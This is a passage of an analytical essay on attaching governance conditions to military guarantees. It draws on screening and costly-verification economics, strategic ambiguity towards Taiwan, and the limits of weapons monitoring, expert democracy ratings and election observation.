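An adversary that is currently deterred would also accept a loss of up to 0.46 to make a partner fail the test. It could bribe officers, forge documents or arm a militia that commits atrocities in the government's name. If the guarantor cannot tell a staged failure from a real one, such sabotage lowers s, and a government that expects to be framed has less reason to behave well. The danger is smaller if the adversary would be punished when caught, which the calculation ignores.

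If a wrongful failure led to an invasion, the guarantor would lose more than B. It might also lose bases, take in refugees and be trusted less by its other partners. If each wrongful failure causes an additional loss of D, the value of the good test falls by 0.07D. In this example, the good test remains better than an open-ended guarantee until D reaches about 29, nearly three times B.

### What accepting a condition reveals

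A guarantor may learn something about a partner from whether it accepts the condition, before running any test. Economists call it screening when one side offers terms that only the kind of party it wants will accept. Screening works only if the terms are a greater burden on the wrong kind of party.

Suppose the guarantor requires partners to open their barracks to inspectors and let parliament control the military budget. The burden of complying is 1 for a well-governed partner, which already does most of this, and 5 for a badly governed one, whose rulers would lose some of their hold on the army. Both value the guarantee at 10, and a partner bears the burden before it takes the test.

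With the good test, a badly governed partner has a 40% chance of passing, so it would give up 5 for an expected benefit of 4, and it declines. A well-governed partner would give up 1 for an expected benefit of 9, and it accepts. The guarantor can therefore tell the two kinds apart by whether they accept, and its expected value rises from 4.5 to 6.3 because no badly governed partner gets the guarantee. With the poor test, a badly governed partner's expected benefit is 6, so it accepts too, and the guarantor learns nothing from acceptance. The same happens when the condition requires only a signature, as long as a badly governed partner has some chance of passing the test.

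A more valuable guarantee makes screening harder. If both partners valued it at 15, even the good test would offer the badly governed one 6, and that partner would accept. A more valuable guarantee encourages rulers who can change to govern better, but it also attracts rulers who will not change and hope to pass anyway.

The guarantor also has to keep the test after screening has worked and only well-governed partners accept, even though its only visible effect is then to fail 10% of them by mistake. If badly governed partners expected the guarantor to drop the test, they would all accept, because they would gain 10 and give up 5.

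Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applies the idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, arguing that states more committed to cooperation will be willing to meet membership criteria and less committed ones will not. Marchesi and Thomas (1999), in *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device*, make a similar argument about debt. A creditor would like to forgive part of what a country owes if the country will use the relief to invest and repay the rest, but it cannot tell which countries will. In their model, a country's willingness to accept the conditions of an International Monetary Fund lending programme can show whether it would invest and repay.

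Some badly governed states can meet such criteria easily. *EU enlargement policy and democratisation in the neighbourhood*, a working paper from July 2026, warns that legal reforms are no longer enough in hybrid regimes, which combine elections with authoritarian practices. It argues that enlargement may strengthen the systems it is supposed to change if the European Union does not deal with informal power structures. A president who controls the army through relatives and old friends gives up little by signing a law on civilian control. A condition would better distinguish well-governed states from badly governed ones if it required something that only a well-governed state could do easily, such as putting a general on trial for killing prisoners.

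### What the economics of costly verification adds

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a related problem in which one side knows something important and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. Most of this work assumes the check is always accurate, so it describes what a guarantor could achieve with a perfect but expensive test.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two people who want to share a risk, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other cannot see without an audit. Townsend shows that the payment between them cannot vary with unaudited income, because the person who knows the income would always report whichever figure cost them least. A guarantor that promised more troops to better-governed partners without inspecting them would face the same problem, since every partner would claim the best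 governance.

In Townsend's model, the best contract with a fixed audit rule looks like ordinary debt, though Townsend also gives an example in which random audits do better. The borrower pays a fixed amount and is audited only if its income is too low to pay it. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim. A guarantor that copied this would leave its partner alone until the partner asked for help. It would need fewer inspections, but the inquiry would begin when the partner was already under attack and might not finish before the war ended.

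Townsend's contracts allow payments between the two sides, but *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) rules them out. In its model, a principal has one thing to give and several candidates who want it, like a guarantor with one air-defence battery and several threatened partners. Each candidate knows how much good the principal would do by choosing it, and the principal can pay for an accurate check. If the principal only asked, every candidate would claim to be the best choice.

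The optimal rule is to name a default recipient and a threshold. If no other candidate makes a claim above the threshold, the default recipient gets the battery without a check. Otherwise the principal checks whoever makes the strongest claim and hands over the battery if the claim is true. The principal can also name itself as the default and keep the battery unless someone proves a strong enough case.

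With only one partner, this leaves the guarantor two sensible options. It can protect the partner without checking, or protect it only if it claims to be well governed and passes a check. In the example with π = 0.7, the first option is worth 2.5. The second is worth 7 minus 0.7 times the cost of a check, because only well-governed partners make the claim and are checked, while badly governed ones know they would be caught. An accurate check is therefore worth using if it costs less than about 6.4.

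The rule can reward secrecy because, other things being equal, the best default recipient is the candidate that is hardest to check. A partner may therefore gain by classifying its military budget or keeping inspectors out. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that the principal may need to change the rule where candidates can make themselves harder to check. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, vary what the candidates know. They find that with a single candidate, any information arrangement that is best for the candidate is the worst possible for the principal. A guarantor therefore has a reason not to let its partner design the system that reports on the partner's governance.

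Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider information that the principal cannot check. Because the principal cannot get candidates to reveal this information truthfully, it should ignore their claims about it and use its own best estimate given what it can check. For example, a guarantor may be able to confirm that parliament votes on the military budget, but not whether officers take orders from the president's brother. It should include only the budget vote in the condition, and consider the risk that the brother is in charge when deciding whether to offer a guarantee at all.

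They say less about checks that make mistakes. If the check is almost perfect, a rule close to the one above is close to optimal. If it is pure noise, the principal should ignore it and pick the candidate with the best prospects based on prior knowledge. The same holds in the two-type model, where a test with s = f = 0.6 would reduce the value of a guarantee from 2.5 to 1.5. They call the range in between "more complex" and leave it open. Tests of governance probably fall in that range.

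Two later papers suggest what a good rule might look like there. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) studies a principal who decides for a group and whose checks sometimes miss a lie. To keep people honest, the principal has to give even those with the weakest case a better chance of getting what they want than it would with perfect checks. In *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017), the principal awards a prize based on candidates' claims, checks those claims only afterwards, and can impose only a limited penalty on a winner who lied. A guarantor that can inspect only after signing, and can take back only part of its support, is in a similar position. With many candidates, the best rule is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draw the winner at random. In both papers, the principal gives people with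 weak cases some chance of success so that they have less to gain by lying.

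## Leaving the guarantee vague instead of attaching conditions

A guarantor that has no good way to test whether a partner meets a condition can drop the condition and leave everyone unsure whether it will fight, as the United States does with its policy of "strategic ambiguity" towards Taiwan. This requires no inspections, and in theory it can restrain a reckless partner without encouraging others to attack that partner. Benson's *Constructing International Security* gives the fullest theory of such promises.

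### How doubt can restrain both sides

Benson treats a vague guarantee as a public promise to fight with some probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adversary gains 2 by attacking if the guarantor stays out and loses 8 if the guarantor fights. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance that the guarantor will fight is below 20%. The partner could also provoke a war, from which it would gain 3 with the guarantor's help and lose 7 without it, so provocation is worthwhile only if the chance of help is above 70%. Any chance between 20% and 70% therefore deters both the adversary and the partner, while a guarantee that everyone considered certain, or no guarantee at all, would deter only one of them.

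The guarantor might instead promise certain but limited help. Benson doubts that anyone would believe such a promise from a powerful state, because once it had joined a war it would want to win. It can more credibly limit the chance that it joins at all, by leaving the decision to something outside its control. His whimsical example is a promise to fight if two randomly chosen world leaders are both taller than a third. He gives the chance of this as 25%, but it is one in three. In practice, many treaties leave the decision to an outside body whose choice nobody can predict when the treaty is signed.

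Schelling thought that the vague treatment of Quemoy weakened the American threat, because an adversary can see a loophole as easily as a partner can. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, an adversary takes anything less than full commitment as a sign that the guarantor will stay out. Benson replies that both arguments ignore moral hazard. If the adversary knows that the guarantor has a troublesome partner to restrain, the vague wording has another explanation, and the adversary cannot treat it as proof of weakness.

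### When the guarantor cannot see who started a war

A condition on the partner's conduct may restrain it better than a vague guarantee, but only if the guarantor can tell who started the war. If the guarantor cannot tell and gives its partner the benefit of the doubt, the partner can provoke a war and blame the adversary, so the guarantee is unconditional in practice. If the guarantor insists on proof that the adversary attacked first, the adversary can disguise its attack, and a partner that really is the victim gets no help.

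A vague promise does not require the guarantor to find out who started a war. It makes help less likely in every war, so the partner gains less by starting one, but a partner that did not start the war faces the same risk of getting no help. An open-ended promise does not require the guarantor to assign blame either, and it suits a guarantor that shares its partner's aims and so has less to fear from emboldening it. Benson therefore predicts that vague and open-ended promises will be more common than conditional ones when the guarantor cannot observe its partner's actions. However, according to a correction in Benson's *Errata* (2013), a guarantor that would promise nothing if it could see who started a war will also promise nothing if it cannot.

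Benson (2012) makes three other predictions in *Testing the Implications for Alliance Design*. The first is that guarantors will be vaguer with partners that want a different outcome to the dispute, since these partners might use the promise to fight for terms the guarantor dislikes. The second is that guarantors will be vaguer when they are much stronger than the partner, because their help then emboldens the partner most. The third is that more powerful partners will tend to get conditional promises, presumably because they gain less from help and a condition is enough to restrain them.

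Benson tested the four predictions statistically on data about past alliances. To test the one about hidden actions, Benson used whether states were neighbours to approximate how hard it would be to see who started a war. This measure is loose because neighbours also fight more often than distant states, which could affect how a guarantor words its promise even if every attack were visible.

*Deterrent Commitments in East Asia* (Benson 2012) compares President Truman's 1950 policy of keeping the Chinese Communists and Nationalists apart in the Taiwan Strait with the US treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and the Nationalists in 1954. The last two are the most useful to compare because the leaders of South Korea and Nationalist China both hoped to reunite their countries by force. A demilitarised zone divided Korea, so an invasion in either direction would have been obvious, and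 the US Senate approved the treaty on the understanding that it applied only to an external armed attack. The skirmishes around Quemoy were much harder to attribute, and the US left its promise there vague.

This fits the theory, but there are only four cases, all with the same guarantor. President Eisenhower also saw little strategic value in the offshore islands, which could explain a weak promise even if the United States had been able to see every raid.

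### What each side has to believe

Once a war begins, a guarantor will presumably do whatever it prefers, so other states need a reason to think its choice is uncertain. In a 2006 model by the political scientists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, which Benson describes, the reason is that the guarantor fears losing its partner. It would suffer losses by fighting, but it does not know whether a partner left to fight alone would align with another power. When the two dangers balance, the guarantor is equally willing to fight or stay out, and game theorists call its unpredictable behaviour a mixed strategy.

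For a vague guarantee to keep the peace, the adversary must think the guarantor is likely enough to fight that a challenge is not worth the risk. The partner must think help is uncertain enough that caution is safer. The adversary and the partner can agree on the chance of help, as in the numerical example above. The guarantor must think the partner might leave, but not be sure that it would.

Timothy Crawford argued earlier that a guarantor could deter the adversary and restrain the partner only if the partner had no other protector to turn to. But Zagare and Kilgour find that deterrence works best when the partner can credibly threaten to leave. Benson objects that their model does not fit Taiwan, which had no alternative protector in the 1950s and has none now. His own theory avoids the problem by assuming that the guarantor can commit itself to a chance of fighting, although it is not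 obvious how a government would do that without an actual lottery.

Snyder suggested making the adversary expect the guarantor to fight and the partner expect to be abandoned. Eisenhower tried this in 1954. His administration told the Nationalists in secret notes that Washington would decide for itself whether to help them, while he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, boasted that they would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons against Communist China. Benson doubts that such a policy can last, because both sides can work out why the guarantor is telling them different things.

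### Ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense

The paper *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller state against a rival. If the great power stays neutral, the rival attacks. If it promises protection, the smaller state spends less on its own defence. Leaving the chance of intervention unknown deters best. Both states can see this policy, but the rival acts as if the great power would fight, while the smaller state acts as if it would not.

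The result depends on a distinction that Daniel Ellsberg drew in 1961 between known and unknown odds. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes a version of his experiment with two urns. One contains 49 white balls and 51 red ones. The other contains 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. People can win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow, and many choose white. No single estimate of the second urn justifies this, since green and yellow cannot both make up less than 49% of it. Economists call this behaviour ambiguity aversion. People who choose white act as if whichever colour they picked from the second urn would turn out to be scarce.

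Suppose the adversary in the earlier example has grown stronger, so that it now gains 8 by attacking if the guarantor stays out and loses only 2 if the guarantor fights. Deterring it takes at least an 80% chance of intervention, but the partner provokes a war if the chance is above 70%, so no single probability restrains both. Now suppose both know only that the chance of intervention is somewhere between 60% and 90%. A cautious adversary plans for 90%, and a cautious partner plans for 60%. Each then expects to lose 1, the adversary by attacking and the partner by provoking a war, so both hold back.

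An optimistic adversary that plans for 60% expects to gain 2 and attacks. The theory therefore depends on players being cautious, and many people are not cautious in this way. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experimental studies in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. The subjects were individuals making small bets, and a government that has already persuaded itself it can win quickly may well be less cautious.

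Cautious players can also sometimes remove the ambiguity. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between green and yellow has a 50% chance of winning, no matter what the urn contains, compared with 49% for betting on white. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) traces this point to Howard Raiffa. In *Ellsberg games and the strategic use of ambiguity*, a player with a single opponent can protect itself by choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed result. Ambiguity can matter more with three players. The same paper describes a mediated negotiation that can end in peace only if ambiguity is an available strategy.

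The result in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* also fails when the rival becomes about as powerful as the guarantor, because the rival can then offer guarantees too. A partner that already plans as if it will get no help has good reason to accept a firm offer from someone else. In the model, the guarantor responds with a firm promise, giving up some deterrence to stop the partner from changing sides. The risk of losing the partner has the opposite effect in Zagare and Kilgour's model, where it keeps the guarantor unpredictable. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* argues that this risk is why the United States is about to abandon strategic ambiguity towards Taiwan. Taiwan is an odd case for the argument, since the other protector would be China, the state that Taiwan needs protection from.

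### Taiwan

The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. That year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which promises Taiwan defensive arms (RSIS, 2021). The act calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by non-peaceful means a matter of "grave concern" and requires the United States to keep the capacity to resist coercion. But as the political scientist Adam Kuź notes in an article for the Modern War Institute, it does not require American forces to fight.

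Benson (2022) defends leaving the American commitment to Taiwan vague in *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*. He argues that China might attack in response to Taiwan moving towards independence, or to prevent a formal alliance between Taiwan and the United States. He thinks a firm American promise would make both dangers worse, and that China would have most reason to strike before the promise took full effect. He cites China's 1954 attack on islands in the Taiwan Strait, which he says was meant to block the defence treaty between Taiwan and the United States. Vagueness also lets the United States sell arms to Taiwan and train its troops without a formal alliance that China might not tolerate.

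Supporters of a clear promise reply that China is much stronger than it was in 1979. *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, one of two opposing papers from Brookings, argues that vagueness now hides American resolve from a government with the means and the incentive to use force. In the numerical example, a 50% chance of intervention would no longer deter such an adversary.

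The sources also disagree about Taiwan's behaviour. According to the theory, a vague promise should make Taiwan prepare to fight alone. War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensibility of Taiwan's New Defense Strategy* (2021) argues that Taiwan instead designed its strategy to make American intervention as likely as possible, even though its forces would not last as long against a Chinese attack. It recommends a clear American promise, so that Taiwan can safely adopt the defence that Washington wants it to have. Benson himself reports that in surveys between 2002 and 2020, 60% to 75% of Taiwanese respondents expected the United States to send troops, so most did not expect to fight alone. Polls cited in Chan's *Taiwan and the Danger of a Sino-American War* (2024) found less confidence in 2022.

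A clear promise could also carry a condition. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* disputes the assumption that restraining both sides requires ambiguity. The United States could, for example, promise to defend Taiwan unless it declared independence. Benson's theory favours conditions when everyone can see the relevant act, as they could with a declaration of independence. Smaller steps, such as a constitutional amendment or a change of official name, would be just as visible, but governments would disagree about whether they counted.

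As of late 2026 the United States has not made the firm promise that *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* expected. The Taipei Times (2025) noted with concern that the latest US National Security Strategy had softened its language on rivalry with China and focused on trade and bargaining. The National Defense Strategy that followed did not mention Taiwan, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026). Some American analysts want to go further. Swaine (2025), for the Quincy Institute, argues for a gradual move to a policy that rules out direct intervention, and the other Brookings paper, *A strategy for staying out*, would replace ambiguity with an explicit policy of non-intervention. In February 2026 the Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* summarised a student debate that raised a mixed option, with a firm promise against invasion and a vague one about blockades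 and lesser pressure.

Kuź thinks this debate pays too little attention to what happens after deterrence fails. A Chinese blockade would make it harder for the United States to stay out, because Japan and the Philippines would be watching. If China tested a promise that looked weak, it could therefore cause the intervention it had thought unlikely. A vague promise that keeps the guarantor's options open before a crisis may stop doing so once the crisis begins.

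### Strategy or indifference

A government that does not care what happens to its partner can make the same vague statements as one that is trying to restrain it. The Cipher Brief's *The Long Arm of China’s Security Services* lists this as a problem with strategic ambiguity and says that such ambiguity often hides uncertainty. Benson accepts that weak support is not always strategic. In the late 1940s the Truman administration gave the Chinese Nationalists money because it had to satisfy their supporters in Washington, but limited the amount because it expected the Nationalists to lose. Benson says it would be a mistake to see this as a clever plan to restrain both sides.

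A vague guarantee deters less when the adversary may mistake it for indifference. If a guarantor would fight 30% of the time, the original adversary in the example stays at peace. If the adversary thinks there is an even chance that the guarantor is indifferent and would never fight, its estimate of the chance of a fight falls to 15% and it attacks. Chan argues that the United States is unlikely to intervene directly for Taiwan, and Chinese leaders may have reached the same conclusion.

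Military preparation is better evidence of intent than official statements. Kuź notes that in the 1958 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, the United States left the limits of its commitment unclear but helped to resupply the islands and prepared its forces. An indifferent guarantor would have had little reason to do either. The evidence is imperfect, because ships and bases in the region also protect Japan, and a government can maintain forces it is unwilling to use.

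### Why vagueness does not improve governance

A vague guarantee makes a provocative partner more cautious because the partner might have to fight alone if it provokes a war. It does not discourage misrule at home, because a president who steals from the defence budget or protects soldiers who kill prisoners is as likely to be helped as one who does neither. For the same reason, the guarantee does not help the guarantor tell good governments from bad ones.

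Under a vague guarantee, rulers might govern better if they suspected that the US Congress, for example, would be more willing to fight for a democracy. That would be an unwritten governance condition, and rulers would have to guess which reforms mattered. They might find it easier to offer the guarantor a base, or to plan their defence so that the guarantor had to step in. Taiwan became a democracy in the 1980s and 1990s, but the American promise had been vague for decades while Taiwan was a dictatorship, so vagueness does not explain the change well.

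A vague guarantee also gives a partner that doubts it will get outside help a reason to build up its own forces. Where the army answers only to the president, this buildup could strengthen the people a governance condition would be meant to restrain.

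## What outsiders can establish about how a partner is governed

A vague guarantee gives a partner's rulers no reason to govern better, so a guarantor that cares about governance has to test it. How often the guarantor accepts bad partners and rejects good ones depends largely on what it examines. Equipment is the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can count it. Written laws are public, but officials may ignore them. Finding out what officials actually do takes far more work, and nobody can observe what they will do in ten years.

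### Weapons and money

The US Defense Department runs a programme called Golden Sentry to monitor the equipment it gives to partners. For the most sensitive items, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices, American officials inspect the partner's storage sites and check serial numbers. They must count each item within 90 days of its entry into the department's database, and again every year.

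Russia's invasion in February 2022 forced the American embassy in Kyiv to close, and its monitoring staff made no counts until July. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of 2 June 2023, $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of closely monitored equipment in Ukraine, or 59%, had not been counted on time. Reuters pointed out that the auditors had not looked into whether anyone had diverted the weapons.

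DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of items overdue for inventory fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, although Ukraine had 64% more items by then. Much of this improvement came from letting the Ukrainian armed forces do the counting. The Defense Department had changed its rules in December 2022 so that a partner in a war zone could report its own inventories, and Ukraine began sending in quarterly lists.

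When Ukraine reported a missile as fired, lost or destroyed, American officials took it off the overdue list, so the lower figure does not mean that someone has seen 88% of the items. Two-thirds of the items still overdue in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and nobody had counted 91% of those since they arrived. The auditors thought that Ukrainian troops had probably fired or lost many of them before anyone recorded firings and losses by serial number.

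The Ukrainian lists also contained mistakes. A later count found 421 items still on hand that troops had reported as lost, destroyed or fired. The American database had no inventory data for 30% of the items that third countries had passed on to Ukraine, because no agreement obliged anyone to tell the responsible offices about such transfers. The State Department had authorised 217 of these transfers by April 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO considered the Defense Department's ability to monitor them limited. Its *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024) added that the department had never assessed whether its wartime procedures did enough to prevent loss or misuse.

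In the latest official account, covering April to June 2026, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) relays a statement from the US military command in Europe that there is no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse of American equipment in Ukraine. How reliable this statement is depends on how closely anyone could check. State Department staff who monitor law-enforcement aid cannot travel near the front, and they have had no outside monitoring contractor since March 2023. Weapons that Russian troops capture count as combat losses, not diversion.

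A partner can fake the results of some of these checks. An officer who has sold a night-vision device cannot produce it when an inspector asks for that serial number, but an officer who has sold a missile could report it as fired, which would leave nothing to inspect. Self-reporting made the records in Ukraine much more complete, but it also made them depend more on the honesty of the people they were meant to check.

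The Pentagon also had a backlog in Israel. Defense News' *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports an inspector general's finding that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the closely monitored items there. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Before the war in Gaza the figure was 69%, so nearly a third of the items lacked records even then, although American officials could travel freely in Israel.

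Money is harder to follow than weapons because it has no serial number. Auditors can confirm that a payment reached a bank account, and they can compare a payroll with the soldiers who turn up. In late 2014 the Iraqi prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that an investigation had found 50,000 "ghost soldiers", men who drew army pay without serving. But an audit of the guarantor's money doesn't cover the partner's own. If a government receives $100 million for army salaries, it can move $100 million of its own budget to the president's personal guard, and an audit of the aid will find nothing wrong.

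Even a perfect inventory of weapons would not show who commands the people holding them. *Why Security Sector Governance Matters in Fragile States* (Kleinfeld and Allen, 2019) describes how the Iraqi army received about $25 billion in security assistance and then fled Mosul in June 2014 from Islamic State fighters whom it outnumbered by more than 30 to one. The paper attributes this to sectarian divisions, patronage and corruption. Inspectors who visited the armouries a month earlier could have accounted for every rifle without learning whether the officers would stay and fight.

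Golden Sentry is meant to verify that partners use American equipment as they agreed to, but storage inspections and serial-number counts reveal little about use. GAO cited the example of jeeps that the United States had given to Guatemala. In one case, the Defense Department concluded that Guatemalan forces had deployed them to intimidate American embassy officials. An inventory that day would still have accounted for the jeeps. Neither the Defense Department nor the State Department had recorded most of the allegations about the jeeps, because neither had a policy for doing so. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations worldwide, but according to GAO its staff still had no clear guidance on which ones to report to the State Department.

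### Laws and institutions

Lawyers can examine a constitution, a military justice code or a defence budget from abroad and will mostly agree on its contents, but they are much less likely to learn from it how the country works. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly, yet the government adopted it in the same year that it held the first of the major Moscow show trials.

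Written law is still useful because a guarantor can learn more from a missing legal safeguard than from one that exists. If no court has jurisdiction over soldiers who kill civilians, nobody will answer for such killings in court, whatever the government promises. If a court does have jurisdiction, the guarantor knows only that a trial is possible. A law can also create records that outsiders can check later. Where parliament must approve every deployment abroad, for example, each deployment should have a dated vote, and one without a vote is a visible breach.

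Checks of this kind are the easiest to satisfy for show, since a government that controls parliament can pass any law it likes. Governments are more tempted to do this when something valuable depends on the result. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy their regulations made it to do business, and governments changed their rules to improve their rank. The bank ended the ranking in 2021 after investigators found irregularities in the data for four countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. A fairly accurate rating may become less accurate once a military guarantee depends on it.

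Kleinfeld and Allen favour an index of how well countries govern their security forces, which the United States could use to decide whom to help and to measure progress. They think much of the necessary information already exists. They want someone other than the US government to manage the index, and they say it should inform decisions rather than determine them. Using the index this way seems wise, because under a fixed formula a partner would know exactly which laws it needed to pass.

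### Expert ratings of what officials do

Some of the most widely used data on how governments behave come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its researchers ask several experts on each country to answer the same detailed questions for each year. Some of these questions are close to what a guarantor wants to know. For example, experts rate how often the government complies with important high court decisions it disagrees with, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always).

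V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine the experts' answers instead of simply averaging them, because one expert's 3 may be another's 2. The model assumes that each expert perceives a country's true level of compliance with some error and then chooses a number according to a personal standard. It estimates the true level, the standards and the size of each expert's errors together.

To compare experts' standards, V-Dem has them rate countries other than their own and short descriptions of imaginary ones. Suppose two experts both give a partner a 3, but one of them gave an imaginary country a 2 when most experts gave it a 3. That expert is evidently strict, so the model treats their 3 for the partner as a sign of better compliance than the other expert's 3. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with everyone else's. This usually makes the scores more accurate, but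 an expert who disagrees with the rest may be the only one who knows, for example, that the president's brother gives the orders.

The result is a best estimate with a range around it, which is wider when there are few experts or they disagree. V-Dem normally publishes a range that should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a guarantor requires a score of at least 0.60, and a partner scores 0.62 with a range from 0.55 to 0.69. The partner's best estimate meets the standard, but if the errors follow a bell curve, there is only a 61% chance that its true score does.

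The range covers disagreement between experts, but not a mistake they all share. If every expert became stricter at once, the change would appear in the model as a worldwide decline in the quality of government. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suspect that something like this has happened. Most evidence of a global decline in democracy rests on expert judgement, so they looked at indicators that involve less of it, such as how well incumbents do in elections, whether they lose and accept defeat, and how many journalists are killed. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

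Little and Meng consider two explanations for the difference. Experts may have become more pessimistic as talk of democratic decline spread, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that do not show up in simple counts. Little and Meng do not rule out the second explanation, but they argue that existing evidence does not establish it.

V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts in several ways and found no evidence of it. They also think the contrast between objective and subjective data is exaggerated. Objective data also depends on judgements, such as whether a journalist died because of their work or whether an election was competitive enough for the incumbent's defeat to count, but these are less visible in the final number. Other critics pointed out that elections are only part of democracy, and that a government can restrict civil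 liberties while still holding competitive votes.

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, used easily observed facts to predict what the expert-based indices should show. They found some decline, but it began later and was smaller than in some of the original indices. This seems the most plausible reading at present, so the experts are probably right about the direction of change but may exaggerate its size.

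This dispute matters less to a guarantor than it might seem, because the guarantor needs to judge one partner, not the world average. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* agrees with Little and Meng on the global trend but still lists Hungary, India and Poland as countries where democracy had weakened. A shared drift in experts' standards would still matter if the guarantor used a fixed threshold. If experts scored every country 0.05 lower, the partner in the example would fall from 0.62 to 0.57 and fail without having changed anything. The guarantor could reduce this problem by comparing the partner with other countries rated in the same year, but this would not help if experts had become especially hard on countries with a bad press.

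Expert ratings and simple counts also tend to err in opposite directions. Pessimistic experts fail partners that deserve to pass, while a guarantor relying on counts passes partners whose rulers have learned to avoid what is counted. When the two agree, a guarantor can be more confident than either would justify alone.

Expert ratings can miss hidden facts because experts rely mostly on what journalists, courts and local organisations have uncovered. If soldiers kill villagers in a closed military zone and nobody gets out to report it, the experts may all agree on a rating that is wrong, and the published range around it will be misleadingly narrow.

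### What election observers see

Election observation is the closest thing to a routine inspection of how a government behaves. Foreign observers visit polling stations, watch the count and often study the campaign for weeks beforehand. In Europe and Central Asia, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sends many of these missions.

The political scientist Susan Hyde used Armenia's 2003 presidential election to measure the effect of election observers. The OSCE had assigned its observers to polling stations almost at random, so the stations they visited and those they did not should otherwise have been alike. In the first round, the incumbent's share of the vote was about six percentage points lower at the visited stations, probably because officials cheated less when foreigners were watching.

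This is good evidence that inspection can change behaviour, but inspectors should not generalise from what they see, because the places they visited looked cleaner than the rest of the country as a result of their presence. Inspectors of barracks or prisons would face the same difficulty. If they choose sites at random and do not announce their visits, they can at least compare outcomes at those sites with outcomes elsewhere, as Hyde did, but they cannot do this if the government chooses the sites.

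Hyde later argued that almost every government had come to invite observers, including those that intended to cheat. At first, an invitation was a sign that a government had little to hide. As more honest governments invited observers, refusing began to look like an admission of cheating, so dishonest governments invited them too and risked being caught. In terms of the screening model, observation stopped separating good governments from bad ones once the bad ones found it worthwhile to accept.

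Governments that accept election observers can also look for friendlier ones. After Azerbaijan's presidential election in 2013, the OSCE's professional observers reported serious problems and rated the count as bad at more than half of the polling stations where they watched it. Visiting members of the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly said the vote had been free and fair, so the government had a favorable verdict it could quote instead.

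Governments can also cheat in ways that observers are less likely to catch. Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno examined elections in 144 countries between 1990 and 2007 and found that high-quality monitoring was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom. They argue that governments that could no longer safely stuff ballot boxes put pressure on judges, officials and journalists instead. Observers tend to go where they expect trouble, which could produce a similar pattern, so Simpser and Donno used several statistical methods to allow for this. If they are right, testing only part of governance can make the rest worse.

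Outsiders may also learn little from an honest election about who controls the army. Foreign observers were broadly positive about Myanmar's 2015 election, which the opposition won by a landslide. The constitution was better evidence of who controlled the use of force. It let the army's commander choose the ministers for defence, home affairs and borders, and gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament. In 2017, while an elected government was in office, soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. The army overthrew that government in 2021.

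### Intentions and future conduct

Intelligence agencies and diplomats try to work out what a partner's rulers intend from intercepted messages, private conversations and past behaviour. Public promises are weak evidence, because a ruler who plans to break them can make them as easily as one who plans to keep them. A sincere ruler may also lose office, and academic forecasters estimate the risk of coups and civil wars.

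Iran is the standard warning that outsiders can misjudge a partner's stability. In August 1978 the CIA judged that the country was not in a revolutionary situation or even close to one. The Shah, one of the most important American partners in the Middle East, fled five months later. The dozens of American F-14 fighters his government had bought passed to a regime hostile to the United States. Even an inspector who had accounted for every aircraft in 1978 would not have known who would own them a year later.

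Better forecasting is of limited help to a guarantor because the events that worry it most are rare. Suppose that 2% of partners will have a coup in the next five years, and that a forecasting system gives a warning for 80% of these and for 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 partners, it would correctly warn about 16 and wrongly warn about 98, so only 14% of its warnings would be justified. A guarantor that withdrew its promise after each warning would abandon about six stable partners for every one that was heading for a coup.

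Past conduct is a better guide than promises, especially when a government had something to lose by behaving well. A government that has put a popular general on trial, for example, has shown that it can prosecute senior officers. But rulers who want a guarantee have reason to behave well until they get it, so their conduct while applying is less informative than their conduct before a guarantee was offered or after it was signed and secure.

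### Why a well-governed partner may refuse inspection

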